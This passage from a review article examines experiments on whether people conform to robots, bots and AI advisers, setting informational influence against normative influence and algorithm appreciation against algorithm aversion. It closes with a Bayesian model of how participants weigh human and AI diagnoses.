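Liel and Zalmanson also found that workers conformed less when they thought their decisions had a large effect on real life. *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?* (2025), a study of people deciding alongside two robots, cites a similar finding that people follow robots' advice mainly when they think little depends on it. Someone convinced that the AI was right would have no reason to abandon its answer when more was at stake, so some of the workers must have known the right answer or could have found it by looking again. But higher stakes would also make a lazy worker look more carefully, so this result doesn't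 show whether workers conformed because of social pressure or to save effort.

Researchers could run a stronger test by recording how sure workers were before they saw the recommendation, then checking whether discomfort still predicted following it among workers who were equally sure. They could also vary who sees the answers. On a crowd-work platform, the person who posts a task normally sees the answers and decides whether to accept the work, so workers may think it safer to agree with that person's AI. This motive would be social, but it would be a wish to please the person rather than the AI.

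### Robots in Asch's line experiment

Robots allow a closer copy of Asch's experiment because they can sit with the subject and answer aloud in turn. Brandstetter and colleagues tried this with four small humanoid robots in *A peer pressure experiment* (2014). Participants compared lines in one task and chose verb tenses in another. They conformed to a group of people in both tasks, but not to the robots.

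*Humans Conform to Robots* (Salomons, van der Linden and colleagues, 2018) describes a further experiment in which Shiomi and Hagita tried to make their robots act more like a group. Each robot looked at the previous robot and then at the next one before answering. Participants still did not conform significantly.

Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, ran the line experiment with 60 adults. Twenty judged the lines alone, 20 with three human confederates, and 20 with three small humanoid robots. The human confederates made participants significantly less accurate in the rounds with wrong answers, and 83% of the participants' errors in this group matched the confederates' answer. The robots had no significant effect. With 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but the participants with robots were, if anything, slightly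 more accurate than those who worked alone.

Children reacted differently. Vollmer and colleagues tested 43 children aged seven to nine, who made more errors with the robots present, but only in the rounds where the robots were wrong. In those rounds, 74% of their errors matched the robots' answer. The study had no group with child confederates, so we cannot tell whether robots influence children as much as other children do. The children may also have deferred to the adult experimenter who had given the robots their role, as Vollmer and colleagues note, so the pressure may have come from a person, as with the crowd workers.

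### Why the robot experiments disagree

Salomons and colleagues suspected that earlier robots had failed because the right answer was too obvious. They replaced the lines with a game based on Dixit, in which players choose which of six whimsical drawings best fits a word. Thirty people each played 20 rounds with three robots. In six of the rounds, the robots all chose the same card, which was reasonable but different from the participant's. Participants who saw the robots' choices before making their final answer changed to match them 29% of the time. Those who did not see them happened to switch to the same card 6% of the time.

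The timing of the switches suggests informational influence. At first, participants conformed about as often as Asch's subjects, but many stopped after the robots had chosen wrong cards. Those errors gave participants a reason to trust the robots' answers less, but should not have weakened any desire to fit in.

Task ambiguity therefore explains much of the conflict. When people can see the answer, they learn little from the robots' opinions, so any conformity must come mostly from normative influence, which robots seem to exert only weakly on adults. People who are unsure can treat agreement among robots as evidence. *Persuasion, pride and prejudice*, a study of students who saw a robot's incorrect maths solution, describes earlier work that separated normative from informational influence. People exerted stronger normative influence than robots or computers did, but all three had similar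 informational influence. This matches the pattern in Hertz and Wiese's experiments with groups of all three kinds.

But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation. According to Vollmer and colleagues, the robots in Brandstetter's experiment had no influence even when the lines were hard to tell apart. Perhaps people who were unsure about the lines had no reason to think a robot could see them better. *Mind in the Machine* (2018) gives some support for this, concluding from a review of earlier experiments that people conform more when a task is difficult and when the other agents seem competent at it, whatever kind of agent they are.

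Researchers have also suggested that robots fail to create pressure because they are not human enough, but the evidence for this is mixed. The robots that influenced adults in the Dixit game were snowman-shaped toys 15 centimetres tall, though they had names, clothes and different voices. *Mind in the Machine* also describes an experiment in which people conformed to virtual humans. Neither realistic behaviour nor the belief that a real person controlled the figures made a detectable difference.

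In *A Minority of One against a Majority of Robots*, Salomons, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues later had 63 participants play another subjective game and concluded that robots can cause normative as well as informational conformity. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Adults still can't resist*, also concluded that a social robot can exert normative influence on adults. They objected that Vollmer's setting, with one person among several robots, is unusual, and studied robots that were a minority in groups of people. Their setting is closer to most workplaces, but the results are harder to interpret, because someone who agrees with a robot in front of other people may be thinking about those people.

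### Bots with names and faces

On-screen experiments show the same difference between questions of fact and matters of opinion. In *Social Conformity to Bots* (2026), 72 students at Heidelberg University answered general-knowledge questions and gave their opinions on economic policy. They answered again after seeing three bots' answers. The instructions made clear that these were bots, but each had a nickname and an AI-generated face.

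On the factual questions, the average conformity score was 63.4%. This score is the share of possible switches towards the bots' answer that students made, minus the share of possible switches away from it. Students who knew fewer of the answers conformed more, as one would expect if they treated the bots as a source of information. On the policy questions, students moved an average of 22.9% of the way to the bots' position.

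The researchers attribute the students' changed answers on policy mainly to normative influence, because such questions have no correct answer. But a student who is unsure about an economic policy may still treat other opinions as informative. The bot label may also have had little effect, since about 90% of the students didn't mention that the other players were bots when asked afterwards to describe them. The experiment can't show whether bots have less influence than people, because no group of students saw the same answers from people.

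A machine can also influence people by acting as their peer. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, had 480 people chat with an AI that tried to persuade them to eat more healthily. For three quarters of them, a second AI, Yuu, joined the chat as another target of the persuasion and began by raising doubts. Compared with participants who talked to the persuader alone, participants changed their attitudes more when Yuu later said it was convinced and less when it said it was still unconvinced.

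Yuu had no special knowledge of nutrition, so its agreement was weak evidence that the advice was good. The effect was also greatest after Yuu had a friendly chat with the participant about daily habits. Both facts make a social explanation more plausible than it would be for an expert program. But participants may not have been conforming, because Yuu's remarks may have contained arguments they found convincing.

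### Panels of AI advisers

Several AIs can form a majority, and *More Isn't Always Better* tested whether their agreement has the same effect as agreement among people. Each of its 348 participants judged 50 cases with advice from one, three or five AIs. Some participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, others whether a defendant would reoffend, and others whether a person would want to see a speed-dating partner again. These tasks were much harder than Asch's. Participants were right about 64% of the time before seeing any advice, and each AI was right 70% of the time.

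Three advisers improved accuracy over one in the income and dating tasks. In the income task, average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7%. Five advisers did not improve accuracy further. The number of advisers had little effect on how often people switched to the majority's answer, but the degree of agreement among them had a large effect. The table shows how often participants switched after first disagreeing with the majority.

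| AIs in the majority | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| 2 of 3 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| 5 of 5 | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| 4 of 5 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 3 of 5 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

Participants often switched to a unanimous panel's answer even when it was wrong. In the income task, participants who started with the right answer kept it only 21% of the time when all three AIs gave the wrong one, compared with 60% when one of the three agreed with them. In panels of five, a single dissenter significantly reduced switching in the reoffending and dating tasks, but not in the income task.

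Participants with no social feelings towards a panel of AIs should still switch to its answer more often when it is unanimous, because unanimity is better evidence than a split vote. If three AIs are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, each vote multiplies the odds by 7/3 and opposing votes cancel out. A unanimous panel would then be right 93% of the time, and a two-to-one majority only 70%. Participants who switched more often when the panel was unanimous could therefore have been responding to the stronger evidence, to pressure from the majority as Asch's subjects did, or to both.

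The same calculation can help detect influences beyond evidence. With independent AIs, a majority of four to one should be as convincing as three to none, because the margin is the same. Yet in every task, participants switched less often when the majority was four out of five than when it was three out of three. The dissenter seems to have weakened the majority by more than the one vote it cancelled, as in Asch's experiments. However, different people saw the two panel sizes, and the study did not test this comparison. The AIs also were not independent, because they were decision trees (simple prediction programs) all trained on the same data. When such similar programs disagree, the case may be difficult, which is a good reason for caution.

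Participants reported feeling little pressure from the AI, with average ratings from about 1.0 to 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. People who felt more pressure switched significantly more often in only two of the study's 12 groups. If pressure had no effect, two or more such results would occur about 12% of the time. People who believed the AI was more intelligent than they were switched significantly more often in three groups, which would happen by chance only about 2% of the time. A few participants described pressure in their comments, including one who felt that they "had to go along" with the majority. Overall, the results fit informational influence better than normative influence, with some normative influence on certain people.

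The study also tested whether panels have more influence when they seem human. Of the 348 participants, 88 saw three AIs with photographs of faces, personal names and a conversational style. These participants switched 63%, 41% and 52% of the time in the three tasks, compared with 64%, 40% and 45% for the plain panels. None of the differences was significant. In the income task, participants with the human-like panel felt more strongly that the decision had been their own. Names and faces may make a program more pleasant to use without making people afraid to contradict it.

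### Spoken and written answers to moral dilemmas

The experiments described so far mostly infer people's motives from their ratings or from the kind of task. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) used a more direct method. They asked each participant to answer aloud and then again on an individual form, and compared the two answers. Someone who only wants to avoid a disagreement can give a different answer on the form.

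The participants were 165 people, each of whom judged 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Earlier research had shown that people conform on such questions. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists a 2013 experiment by Kundu and Cummins, in which 33 students conformed strongly to a human group. Venerina and colleagues assigned their participants to a control group, which saw no one else's answers, or to one of three other groups:

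- In the human group, the participant joined a video call with six confederates, who all gave the same answers. The participant always spoke third from last, after four of them.
- In the AI group, the participant heard short answers in a synthetic voice, supposedly from an autonomous AI. The researchers had recorded the answers in advance.
- In the AI-with-reasons group, the same kind of voice also gave one or two sentences of justification, such as an appeal to minimising harm.

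In 12 of the dilemmas, the confederates or the AI gave an answer that went against accepted moral norms. On an index where lower numbers mean more conformity, the human group averaged 1.12, the AI-with-reasons group 1.23 and the AI group 1.56. The AI with reasons influenced people about as much as the human majority did, with no significant difference, while the AI without reasons had much less influence.

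In the human group, 56.15% of spoken answers "dramatically differed" from what the same people wrote down. The figure was 2.6% for the AI with reasons and 0.8% for the AI without them.

The gap between spoken and written answers was tiny in the AI group, which is unsurprising because people who were not influenced had no reason to write something different from what they had said. The more important comparison is between the human group and the AI-with-reasons group, because the AI with reasons moved people about as far as the human majority did. If both had worked mainly through a wish to avoid open disagreement, both should have produced a large gap, but only the human group did. Most people in that group seem to have gone along with the majority in public without being persuaded, while those who heard the AI's reasons mostly stood by their answers in writing.

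The gap is stronger evidence than a difference in questionnaire ratings because it comes from what the same people did moments apart. Commitment should also lead people to write what they have just said. It may have helped keep the gap small in the AI groups, but it did not prevent a large one in the human group. *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* cites an experiment with a similar split, in which children as young as four conformed more when speaking in public than when pointing in private.

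The interviews fit this interpretation. One member of the human group mentioned a fear of judgement and of some kind of social punishment. A member of the AI group asked, "what is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me." On general questionnaires, however, the groups did not differ significantly in mood change or reported mental effort. This is a reason to be cautious about using self-reported discomfort to measure social pressure, though Liel and Zalmanson's question asked specifically about disagreement and may have been more sensitive.

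This is good evidence that the two groups conformed for different reasons, but weaker evidence that the reasons differed because one source was a machine. Participants faced either six people who gave only answers or one AI voice that also gave arguments. One person giving the same arguments might also have changed people's private judgments, and six AI voices might have produced some public compliance. The experiment tested neither condition.

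The sample was also small, with about 41 people in each group, all recruited in Russia by a research agency. Nearly all of those who completed a test of thinking style had what the researchers call a holistic style, so the results may not apply elsewhere. The paper does not define "dramatically differed" or make clear whether the conformity index used the spoken or the written answers. It describes the scripted answers as deontological, meaning that they followed moral rules regardless of consequences, but in one of its examples the AI favours an option because it saves more lives. These problems make the exact conformity scores hard to interpret, but they are less likely to explain a gap of 56% against 2.6%, since all the groups answered the same dilemmas in the same two ways.

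## Experiments that label the same advice as human or machine

Venerina and colleagues could not isolate the effect of having a machine adviser, because their human and AI groups differed in other ways. Experiments can avoid this problem by changing only the label on the advice, as the Dutch school-board experiments did. The quality and wording of the advice stay the same and participants are assigned a label at random, so any reliable difference between the groups must come from what people think of the source.

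Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, explain why experiments need to compare an algorithm's advice with a person's. Many earlier studies asked people to choose between an algorithm's answer and their own. But people discount nearly all advice, typically moving only 30% to 35% of the way towards another person's estimate, when averaging the two would usually be more accurate. Someone who rejects an algorithm's answer may therefore be overconfident without particularly disliking machines.

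The label also has to be believable, and preferably true. Logg and colleagues did this by using the average of many people's estimates as the advice. People made the estimates and a calculation combined them, so the researchers could truthfully attribute the advice to either people or an algorithm.

### Estimating the size of a crowd

Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, tested whether people's preference between advice from an algorithm and advice from other people depends on how hard the task is. Their three experiments included about 1,500 online workers in total. Each participant estimated how many people were in ten photographs, saw advice after each estimate, and then estimated again. The advice supposedly came either from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or from "the average guess of 5000 other people". The photographs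 showed between 15 and 5,000 people, and each easy picture was an enlarged quarter of a hard one.

In the first experiment, 530 participants each saw only one of the two labels, and the advice was always the true number. The algorithm label raised the weight participants gave the advice by 0.11 on easy pictures, and by 0.04 more than that on hard ones. In the second experiment, 514 participants each saw both labels, on five pictures apiece. The label's effect on easy pictures fell to 0.03, which was not statistically significant, but it was again 0.04 larger on hard pictures. People who saw both labels therefore preferred the algorithm only when the counting was hard.

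In the third experiment, half the advice was wrong, giving twice the true number. Participants gave wrong advice less weight than correct advice, and the drop was larger for the algorithm (more than 0.14) than for the crowd (0.11). Bogert and colleagues conclude that people penalise algorithms more heavily for bad advice, but the difference is small and may partly arise because participants gave the algorithm's advice more weight to begin with. Despite this larger penalty, their regression implies that wrong advice still moved people about 0.06 further when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm rather than a crowd, even on easy pictures.

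In the first experiment, participants who received algorithmic advice also became more confident in their own first estimates and spent less time on later pictures. They may have made less effort because they expected help, which a measure of weight on advice would not show.

The paper's title contrasts algorithms with social influence, but this crowd could exert hardly any social pressure. Participants answered alone and never met the 5,000 people, who couldn't approve of their answers or object to them. The experiments therefore compared two sources of information, and they don't show whether a reviewer in the benefits office would find it harder to contradict a program than a colleague at the next desk.

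### More changes but fewer correct answers

Bogert, Lauharatanahirun and Schecter (2022), in *Human preferences toward algorithmic advice in a word association task*, tested creative thinking instead of counting. Each of the 154 participants answered 18 questions that asked for the word linking several others, as "cheese" links "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake". They received advice that supposedly came from an algorithm or the consensus of other people. Half of the advice was wrong.

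People who were told the advice came from an algorithm changed their answers 31% of the time, compared with 18% for those told it came from a crowd. The algorithm group also reported more confidence in their final answers, but only 66.5% of those answers were correct, compared with 79.7% in the crowd group. Their trust in algorithms seems to have misled them.

Much of the difference, however, was there before anyone saw advice. The paper reports how many answers people changed and how many of those changes produced a correct answer, which is enough to work out how each group started:

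| | Algorithm label | Crowd label |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 58.9% | 72.9% |
| Wrong first answers that people changed | 67.7% | 60.2% |
| Wrong first answers that people corrected | 26.8% | 32.8% |
| Correct first answers that people abandoned | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Final answers that were correct | 66.5% | 79.7% |

The algorithm group made more changes partly because it had more wrong answers to change. Its accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points after the advice, slightly more than the crowd group's 7. If both groups had started with 65% of their answers correct and then behaved as the table shows, they would have finished at about 71% and 75%, a gap of 4 points instead of 13.

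A smaller disadvantage therefore remains for people with the algorithm label, who gave up correct answers more often and corrected fewer of their mistakes. But the crowd group may have been better at the test, and so better at recognising a correct answer. It isn't clear why the groups started so far apart. Chance may have put stronger solvers in the crowd group, or people who expected an algorithm's help may have tried less hard at first. The experiment is good evidence that the algorithm label made people more willing to change their answers, but weak evidence that this greatly reduced their accuracy.

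### Algorithm appreciation

Logg and colleagues found a preference for algorithms in several other tasks. The table gives the average weight participants placed on the advice in each task, where the advice was identical under the two labels.

| Task | Human source | Weight with human label | Weight with algorithm label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing someone's weight from a photograph | Average of earlier participants | 0.30 | 0.45 |
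| The same task with new participants | One other participant | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Predicting songs' chart positions | 275 people | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predicting romantic attraction | 48 people | 0.26 | 0.38 |

In the first task, participants who saw the algorithm label read that an algorithm had run calculations on earlier participants' estimates. Both groups therefore knew that the advice was based on human guesses, but the group that thought an algorithm had processed those guesses gave the advice 50% more weight.

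The researchers also asked 119 academics to predict the result of the attraction experiment. On average, the academics expected people to give more weight to the human advice. They were predicting algorithm aversion, the tendency to give an algorithm's advice less weight than its accuracy warrants, often after seeing it err. The best-known evidence for it is a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people became less willing to use an algorithm after watching it make mistakes. Logg's participants never saw how well their algorithm performed, so the two findings are compatible.

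People's high opinion of themselves may explain some of the apparent aversion. In another of Logg's experiments, participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm's, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own.

People can prefer an algorithm's advice to another person's and still rely on it too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, some participants learned that their advice came from one person picked at random from a pool of 314. Others learned that it came from an algorithm based on all 314 people's estimates. The best weight to give the advice would have been about 0.5 for the single person and close to 1 for the algorithm, but the actual weights were 0.24 and 0.34. This counts as appreciation of the algorithm because participants gave it more weight than the person, but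 as aversion because they fell further short of the best weight for it.

### Counting dots and interpreting pictures

All of these tasks had a correct answer, even the romance task, in which participants predicted what someone else would feel. In *Social influences in the digital era*, Riva, Aureli and Silvestrini (2022) compared a task of this kind with one that had no correct answer. They showed participants an AI's answer and another person's at the same time, and switched which source gave which answer.

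In the first study, 156 people saw pictures of 138 to 288 white dots for seven seconds each. They also saw estimates from an AI and a human, one always 15% too high and the other always 15% too low. Participants' own estimates were closer to the AI's, differing from it by an average of 26% of the participant's estimate, compared with 31% for the human's. When asked which source was more accurate, 121 chose the AI and 21 the human, although the two were equally far from the truth. When participants estimated the same pictures again without advice, those who had seen high numbers from the AI still gave higher estimates than those who had seen low ones. Such persistence is more typical of informational than of normative influence.

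The second study used pictures from Dixit, the card game in which Salomons and colleagues had found that people conformed to robots. Participants judged each picture on an 11-point scale with a possible one-word description at each end, one supposedly from the AI and the other from a person. The 102 participants placed their answers an average of 4.74 points from the person's word and 5.26 from the AI's. The midpoint was 5 points from each, so answers did lean toward the person's word, but by only about a quarter of a point. Participants did not consider either source significantly more accurate.

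*The Type of Task Matters* reports a similar division across six tasks with 245 participants. People conformed more to AI when counting dots and answering some knowledge questions, and more to humans on moral judgments, opinions and aesthetic evaluations. The division between objective and subjective tasks fits these results reasonably well but doesn't fully explain them, because how objective participants thought a task was did not consistently predict whose answers they followed. Their previous use of generative AI did not consistently predict this either.

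People's beliefs about how well each source does the particular task may be a better explanation. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022) recruited over 1,100 crowd workers for several experiments with identical advice labelled as human or AI. People expected an AI to do better than the average person on three tasks, but worse on the fourth, detecting sarcasm. The table shows how often they noticeably changed their answers after seeing the advice.

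| Task | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Dating a painting | 46.0% | 52.3% |
| Recognising a city | 48.2% | 54.5% |
| Judging someone's income | 41.8% | 47.5% |
| Detecting sarcasm | 39.8% | 34.0% |

Participants were more likely to respond to whichever source they thought was better at the task. Once they responded, they moved about equally far under either label. The researchers therefore describe advice-taking as two steps, in which people first decide whether to use the advice and then how much to change. In these experiments the label affected only the first step.

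### Identifying aircraft

The experiments above described both sources in neutral or equally favourable terms. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) also varied how thoroughly the source was said to have been tested. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide, from features such as the shape of its wings and tail, whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants did ten timed rounds. In most of these, they gave an answer, received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

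Some participants read that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" for the task (Horowitz and Kahn's high-confidence condition), and others read that it was still being tested and trained (the low-confidence condition). Recommendations from the extensively tested human analyst influenced participants the most, but when the adviser was still being tested and trained, the AI influenced them more than the human did.

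The same words may suggest different levels of accuracy for the two sources. A human analyst still in training sounds like a beginner, while an AI system in testing may sound nearly finished. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people prefer even an incompletely trained algorithm to an analyst who might make human mistakes.

Participants' self-confidence also affected how often they switched their answers. Those who had identified every practice aircraft correctly switched about 20% of the time after a well-tested AI agreed or disagreed with them, and 16% of the time with an AI in training. With a well-tested human analyst, the rate stayed at about 24% regardless of how well participants had done in practice. Participants who did better in practice were thus less willing to follow the AI, but no less willing to follow a qualified person.

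Horowitz and Kahn also related switching to participants' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. After adjustment for other characteristics, the predicted rate of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. They interpret the peak as automation bias among people who know a little about AI and overestimate what they know. But these figures count every switch, whether the recommendation was right or wrong, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean more mistakes.

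### West Point cadets and the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had been to university and were no older than 25.

The source made little difference to the cadets, who switched 6.5% of the time for the AI and 6.1% for the human analyst. The description of the adviser's testing mattered much more. Cadets switched 8.5% of the time when they read that the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when they read that it was still in training. Neither the source nor the testing made a significant difference to the matched public, who switched between 11% and 12% of the time in all conditions. Summary tables in the same paper give overall rates about twice as high for both groups, so the comparisons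 are more reliable than the absolute levels.

Kahn and colleagues then looked for errors in only the easier rounds, where participants could check every feature of the aircraft against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong AI identification in 3.9% of the rounds with AI advice, and the public in 9.0%. Among rounds in which the AI was wrong, the adjusted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. These switches are commission errors, like those Skitka's students made.

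The cadets seem to have been less prone to automation bias, but the comparison doesn't show that military training was the reason. They were better at the task from the start, getting 77% of practice answers correct, compared with 52% for the public. They also knew more about AI, all came from one country, and took part three years later, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and AI background, but could not adjust for the year. The two groups also held different beliefs about AI. Many more of the public agreed than disagreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed.

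The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of these rounds, which it counts as algorithm aversion. This figure is probably much too high. The analysis covers 516 rounds for the cadets, almost exactly the number of easy rounds in which they would have received any AI advice (236 × 5 × 0.44 ≈ 519). It therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI confirmed a correct first answer. Cadets who kept their answer in those rounds would count as having rejected the advice, even though they 	agreed with it.

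### Equal acceptance, but slower decisions

People may accept advice from two sources equally often but still treat the sources differently. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) looked for such a difference in response times. Participants saw X-rays with advice on whether a bone was broken, and pressed a key to agree or disagree. The advice was labelled as coming from an AI in one block of trials and from humans in the other.

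In the first experiment, with 46 people, the human advice supposedly came from other participants. People agreed with the two sources about equally often but took 90 milliseconds longer to respond to the AI. In the second, with another 46 people, the human advice supposedly came from trained radiologists. People again responded more slowly to the AI, by 47 milliseconds. For one kind of image, intact bones that the advice correctly called intact, they agreed with the radiologists slightly more often (92% of the time) than with the AI (88%).

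To interpret the delay, van Maanen and colleagues used a model of decision-making in which a person gathers evidence for each possible answer until one of them reaches a threshold. In simplified form:

response time = time for seeing and pressing the key + distance to the threshold / rate of gathering evidence

People could be slower with AI advice because they gather evidence more slowly or because they require more of it. The model's estimates supported the second explanation. When people agreed with correct advice in the first experiment, the estimated distance, which represents how much evidence they required, was 3.51 for human advice and 3.90 for AI advice. The rate at which they gathered evidence was 4.01 for both. Dividing the extra 0.39 by 4.01 gives about 0.1 seconds, close to the delay the researchers observed.

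Participants therefore seem to have been a little more careful with the AI, even though this rarely changed their answers. In the first experiment, a coding mistake made the AI's advice correct slightly less often than the human advice (64% against 67%), which might have justified some caution. But the delay appeared again in the second experiment, where both sources were correct 60% of the time. The evidence for a higher threshold was weaker there, and the researchers did not check whether participants believed the labels.

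This greater care does not necessarily contradict Bogert's finding that people who received algorithmic advice spent less time on later photographs, because the two studies timed different steps. Van Maanen timed people as they evaluated advice, while Bogert timed them as they made their own estimates before seeing it. A person could put less effort into a first estimate because advice is coming and still examine that advice carefully.

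### Why the results conflict

Differences in the task explain only some of the disagreement between studies. People prefer the algorithm for counting and the human for interpreting pictures, yet Horowitz and Kahn's participants preferred the well-tested human on a visual task with a definite answer. The effect of difficulty also varies between studies. Bogert and colleagues, using photographs of crowds, found that people preferred the algorithm more strongly when the counting was harder, but they cite earlier experiments in which difficulty made no difference or made people rely less on algorithms.

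The human source also varied, from one anonymous participant to 5,000 people or a panel of radiologists. A large crowd should be much more reliable than one person, but participants seem to have given it little extra credit. In Logg's weight-guessing task, the algorithm's advantage was 0.15 whether the human advice came from one person or from an average, though this comparison is rough because the two experiments recruited different kinds of people. Advisers' qualifications seem to matter more than how many advisers there are. The well-tested analyst had an advantage over the well-tested AI, the radiologists had a slight advantage on one kind of X-ray, and the Dutch civil servants followed consultants more often than an algorithm. People who prefer algorithms to anonymous strangers may therefore not prefer them to a senior colleague.

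The recipient's expertise also matters. Logg and colleagues gave forecasting questions to 70 national security professionals and 301 online workers. The workers gave more weight to advice labeled as coming from an algorithm than to advice labeled as coming from people, while the professionals gave little weight to either. As a result, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the workers' when the advice carried the algorithm label, even though the advice on one of the three forecasts gave only a 12% chance to an event that did happen. Vodrahalli and colleagues similarly found no preference among 37 dermatologists deciding whether to take a sample from a skin lesion. The dermatologists responded to 29.7% of the AI's suggestions and 29.8% of the human ones. The label can make little difference to experts who discount all advice, so finding no preference among them may reflect confidence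 in themselves more than equal trust in the two sources.

Information about reliability can make the label matter less, as it did for the cadets, or interact with it, as it did in Horowitz and Kahn's larger sample. Few of these experiments let people learn about reliability from experience. Someone who has worked with a scoring program for a year has seen some of its mistakes, and Dietvorst's results suggest that seeing them could reverse a strong initial preference.

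### Why a label cannot identify the motive

Labeling advice as human or machine can change how accurate people expect it to be. It can also change how comfortable they are disagreeing with the source or admitting that its answer is better than theirs.

In Logg's first experiment, participants gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when it was labelled as an algorithm's and 0.30 when it was labelled as other people's. By the usual formula for the best weight on advice, these weights would be right for someone who thinks the algorithm's typical error is 1.1 times their own and the other people's is 1.5 times. These beliefs would explain the whole effect of the label without any social motive. But the same weights could come from people who think the two sources are equally accurate and dislike giving way to other participants.

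People's answers to questions about accuracy mostly favour the first explanation. Riva's participants thought the AI was better at counting dots, and in Vodrahalli's experiments the label had no clear effect once the researchers accounted for which source people thought was better. But both studies normally asked about accuracy after the task, so people may also have said a source was accurate to justify having followed it.

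Telling participants how accurate each source is helps only if they believe it. In the main experiments by Vodrahalli and colleagues, participants read that their adviser was 80% accurate, whether it was labelled human or AI, but their views about humans and AI still predicted whether they used the advice. That link did not appear in further groups who dated the same paintings but read a figure of 65% or 95%, so the stated accuracy may affect how much such views matter.

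Researchers can also vary something that should matter only for social reasons. Medical Xpress (2022) describes a brain-imaging study by Mahmoodi and colleagues that examined reciprocity, the tendency to take more account of people who have taken account of us. Activity in one brain region reflected the weight of human and AI advice similarly when the advice served as information, but reciprocity affected that activity only when the adviser was human. Comparing labels alone could have missed this difference, because people might follow both advisers equally often but want acceptance from only one.

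## Weighing human and machine advice in the same decision

People at work often get advice from a person and a program at once, and the two may conflict. A reviewer in the benefits office who sees a high fraud score and hears a colleague's doubts about it has to decide how much weight to give each. Zhong and colleagues studied this problem by giving participants advice from humans and AI in the same decision, telling them how accurate each adviser was, and estimating how much weight they gave to each.

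### The diagnosis experiment

The researchers used the task described earlier, a choice between appendicitis and diverticulitis in which a symptom and up to three clinicians' diagnoses are each right 66.7% of the time, independently of one another. For the first of two studies, they recruited 60 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, excluding anyone with a background in computer science. Each participant worked through 52 scenarios, in which the clinicians were human, AI or a mixture.

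Participants chose an illness and stated the probability, from 50% to 100%, that they were right. They earned two pence for a correct diagnosis and three more if the stated probability was within five percentage points of the correct one. The screen showed the advisers in an abstract form because many earlier experiments had given machines faces or bodies, which mixed the effect of being a machine with the effect of looking human. Participants made no diagnosis before seeing the advice, so they had no earlier answer to defend.

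### From Bayes' rule to weights

Call appendicitis A and diverticulitis S. Under Bayes' rule, each piece of evidence changes the odds of A as follows:

odds after = odds before × (chance of this evidence if A is true / chance of this evidence if S is true)

The odds start at 1. The ratio in brackets is 66.7 / 33.3 = 2 for any symptom or diagnosis that points to A, and 1/2 for any that points to S. The pieces of evidence are independent, so their ratios multiply.

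Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69 and that of 1/2 is −0.69, so:

log-odds of A = 0.69 × (pieces pointing to A − pieces pointing to S)

This equation counts every piece equally, which people may not do. Schöbel, Rieskamp and Huber (2016), in *Social Influences in Sequential Decision Making*, devised the medical task for human advisers and gave each source its own weight. With AI clinicians added, the model becomes:

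log-odds of A = intercept + 0.69 × (*w*₁ × own evidence + *w*₂ × human advice + *w*₃ × AI advice)

"Human advice" is the number of human diagnoses of A minus the number of human diagnoses of S, and the other two terms are defined the same way. The intercept allows for a general leaning towards one illness. Zhong and colleagues then fitted the weights to the probabilities participants had stated.

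A weight of 1 means people respond to a source exactly as Bayes' rule requires. At 0 they ignore it, and at 2 they treat one diagnosis as if it were two. This scale differs from weight on advice, where 1 means adopting the advice completely.

### Too much weight on the symptom

The table shows the estimated weights. Its last column gives the accuracy at which each weight would have been correct, calculated from the odds the weight implies.

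| Source | Weight | 95% confidence interval | Accuracy that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own evidence (the symptom) | 1.41 | 1.04 to 1.77 | 72.7% |
| Human advice | 1.00 | 0.78 to 1.24 | 66.7% |
| AI advice | 0.87 | 0.67 to 1.07 | 64.6% |

Human advice had almost exactly the influence it deserved. The difference between human and AI advice was statistically significant even though their intervals overlap, because the same people weighed both. The interval for AI advice includes 1, so the evidence that people gave it too little weight is weaker than the evidence that they gave it less weight than human advice.

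Suppose the symptom points to A and two clinicians say S. Leaving out the intercept, the model gives these results:

| Calculation | Log-odds of A | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 0.69 × (1 − 2) = −0.69 | 0.33 |
| Estimated weights, two human advisers | 0.69 × (1.41 − 2.00) = −0.41 | 0.40 |
| Estimated weights, two AI advisers | 0.69 × (1.41 − 1.74) = −0.23 | 0.44 |

Since human advice has a weight of 1, the whole rise from 0.33 to 0.40 comes from overweighting the symptom. Replacing the humans with AI clinicians adds only another 0.04. If participants had weighted the symptom correctly and still discounted the AI, they would have put the probability of A at 0.37. They therefore erred more by trusting their own evidence too much than by preferring human advisers.

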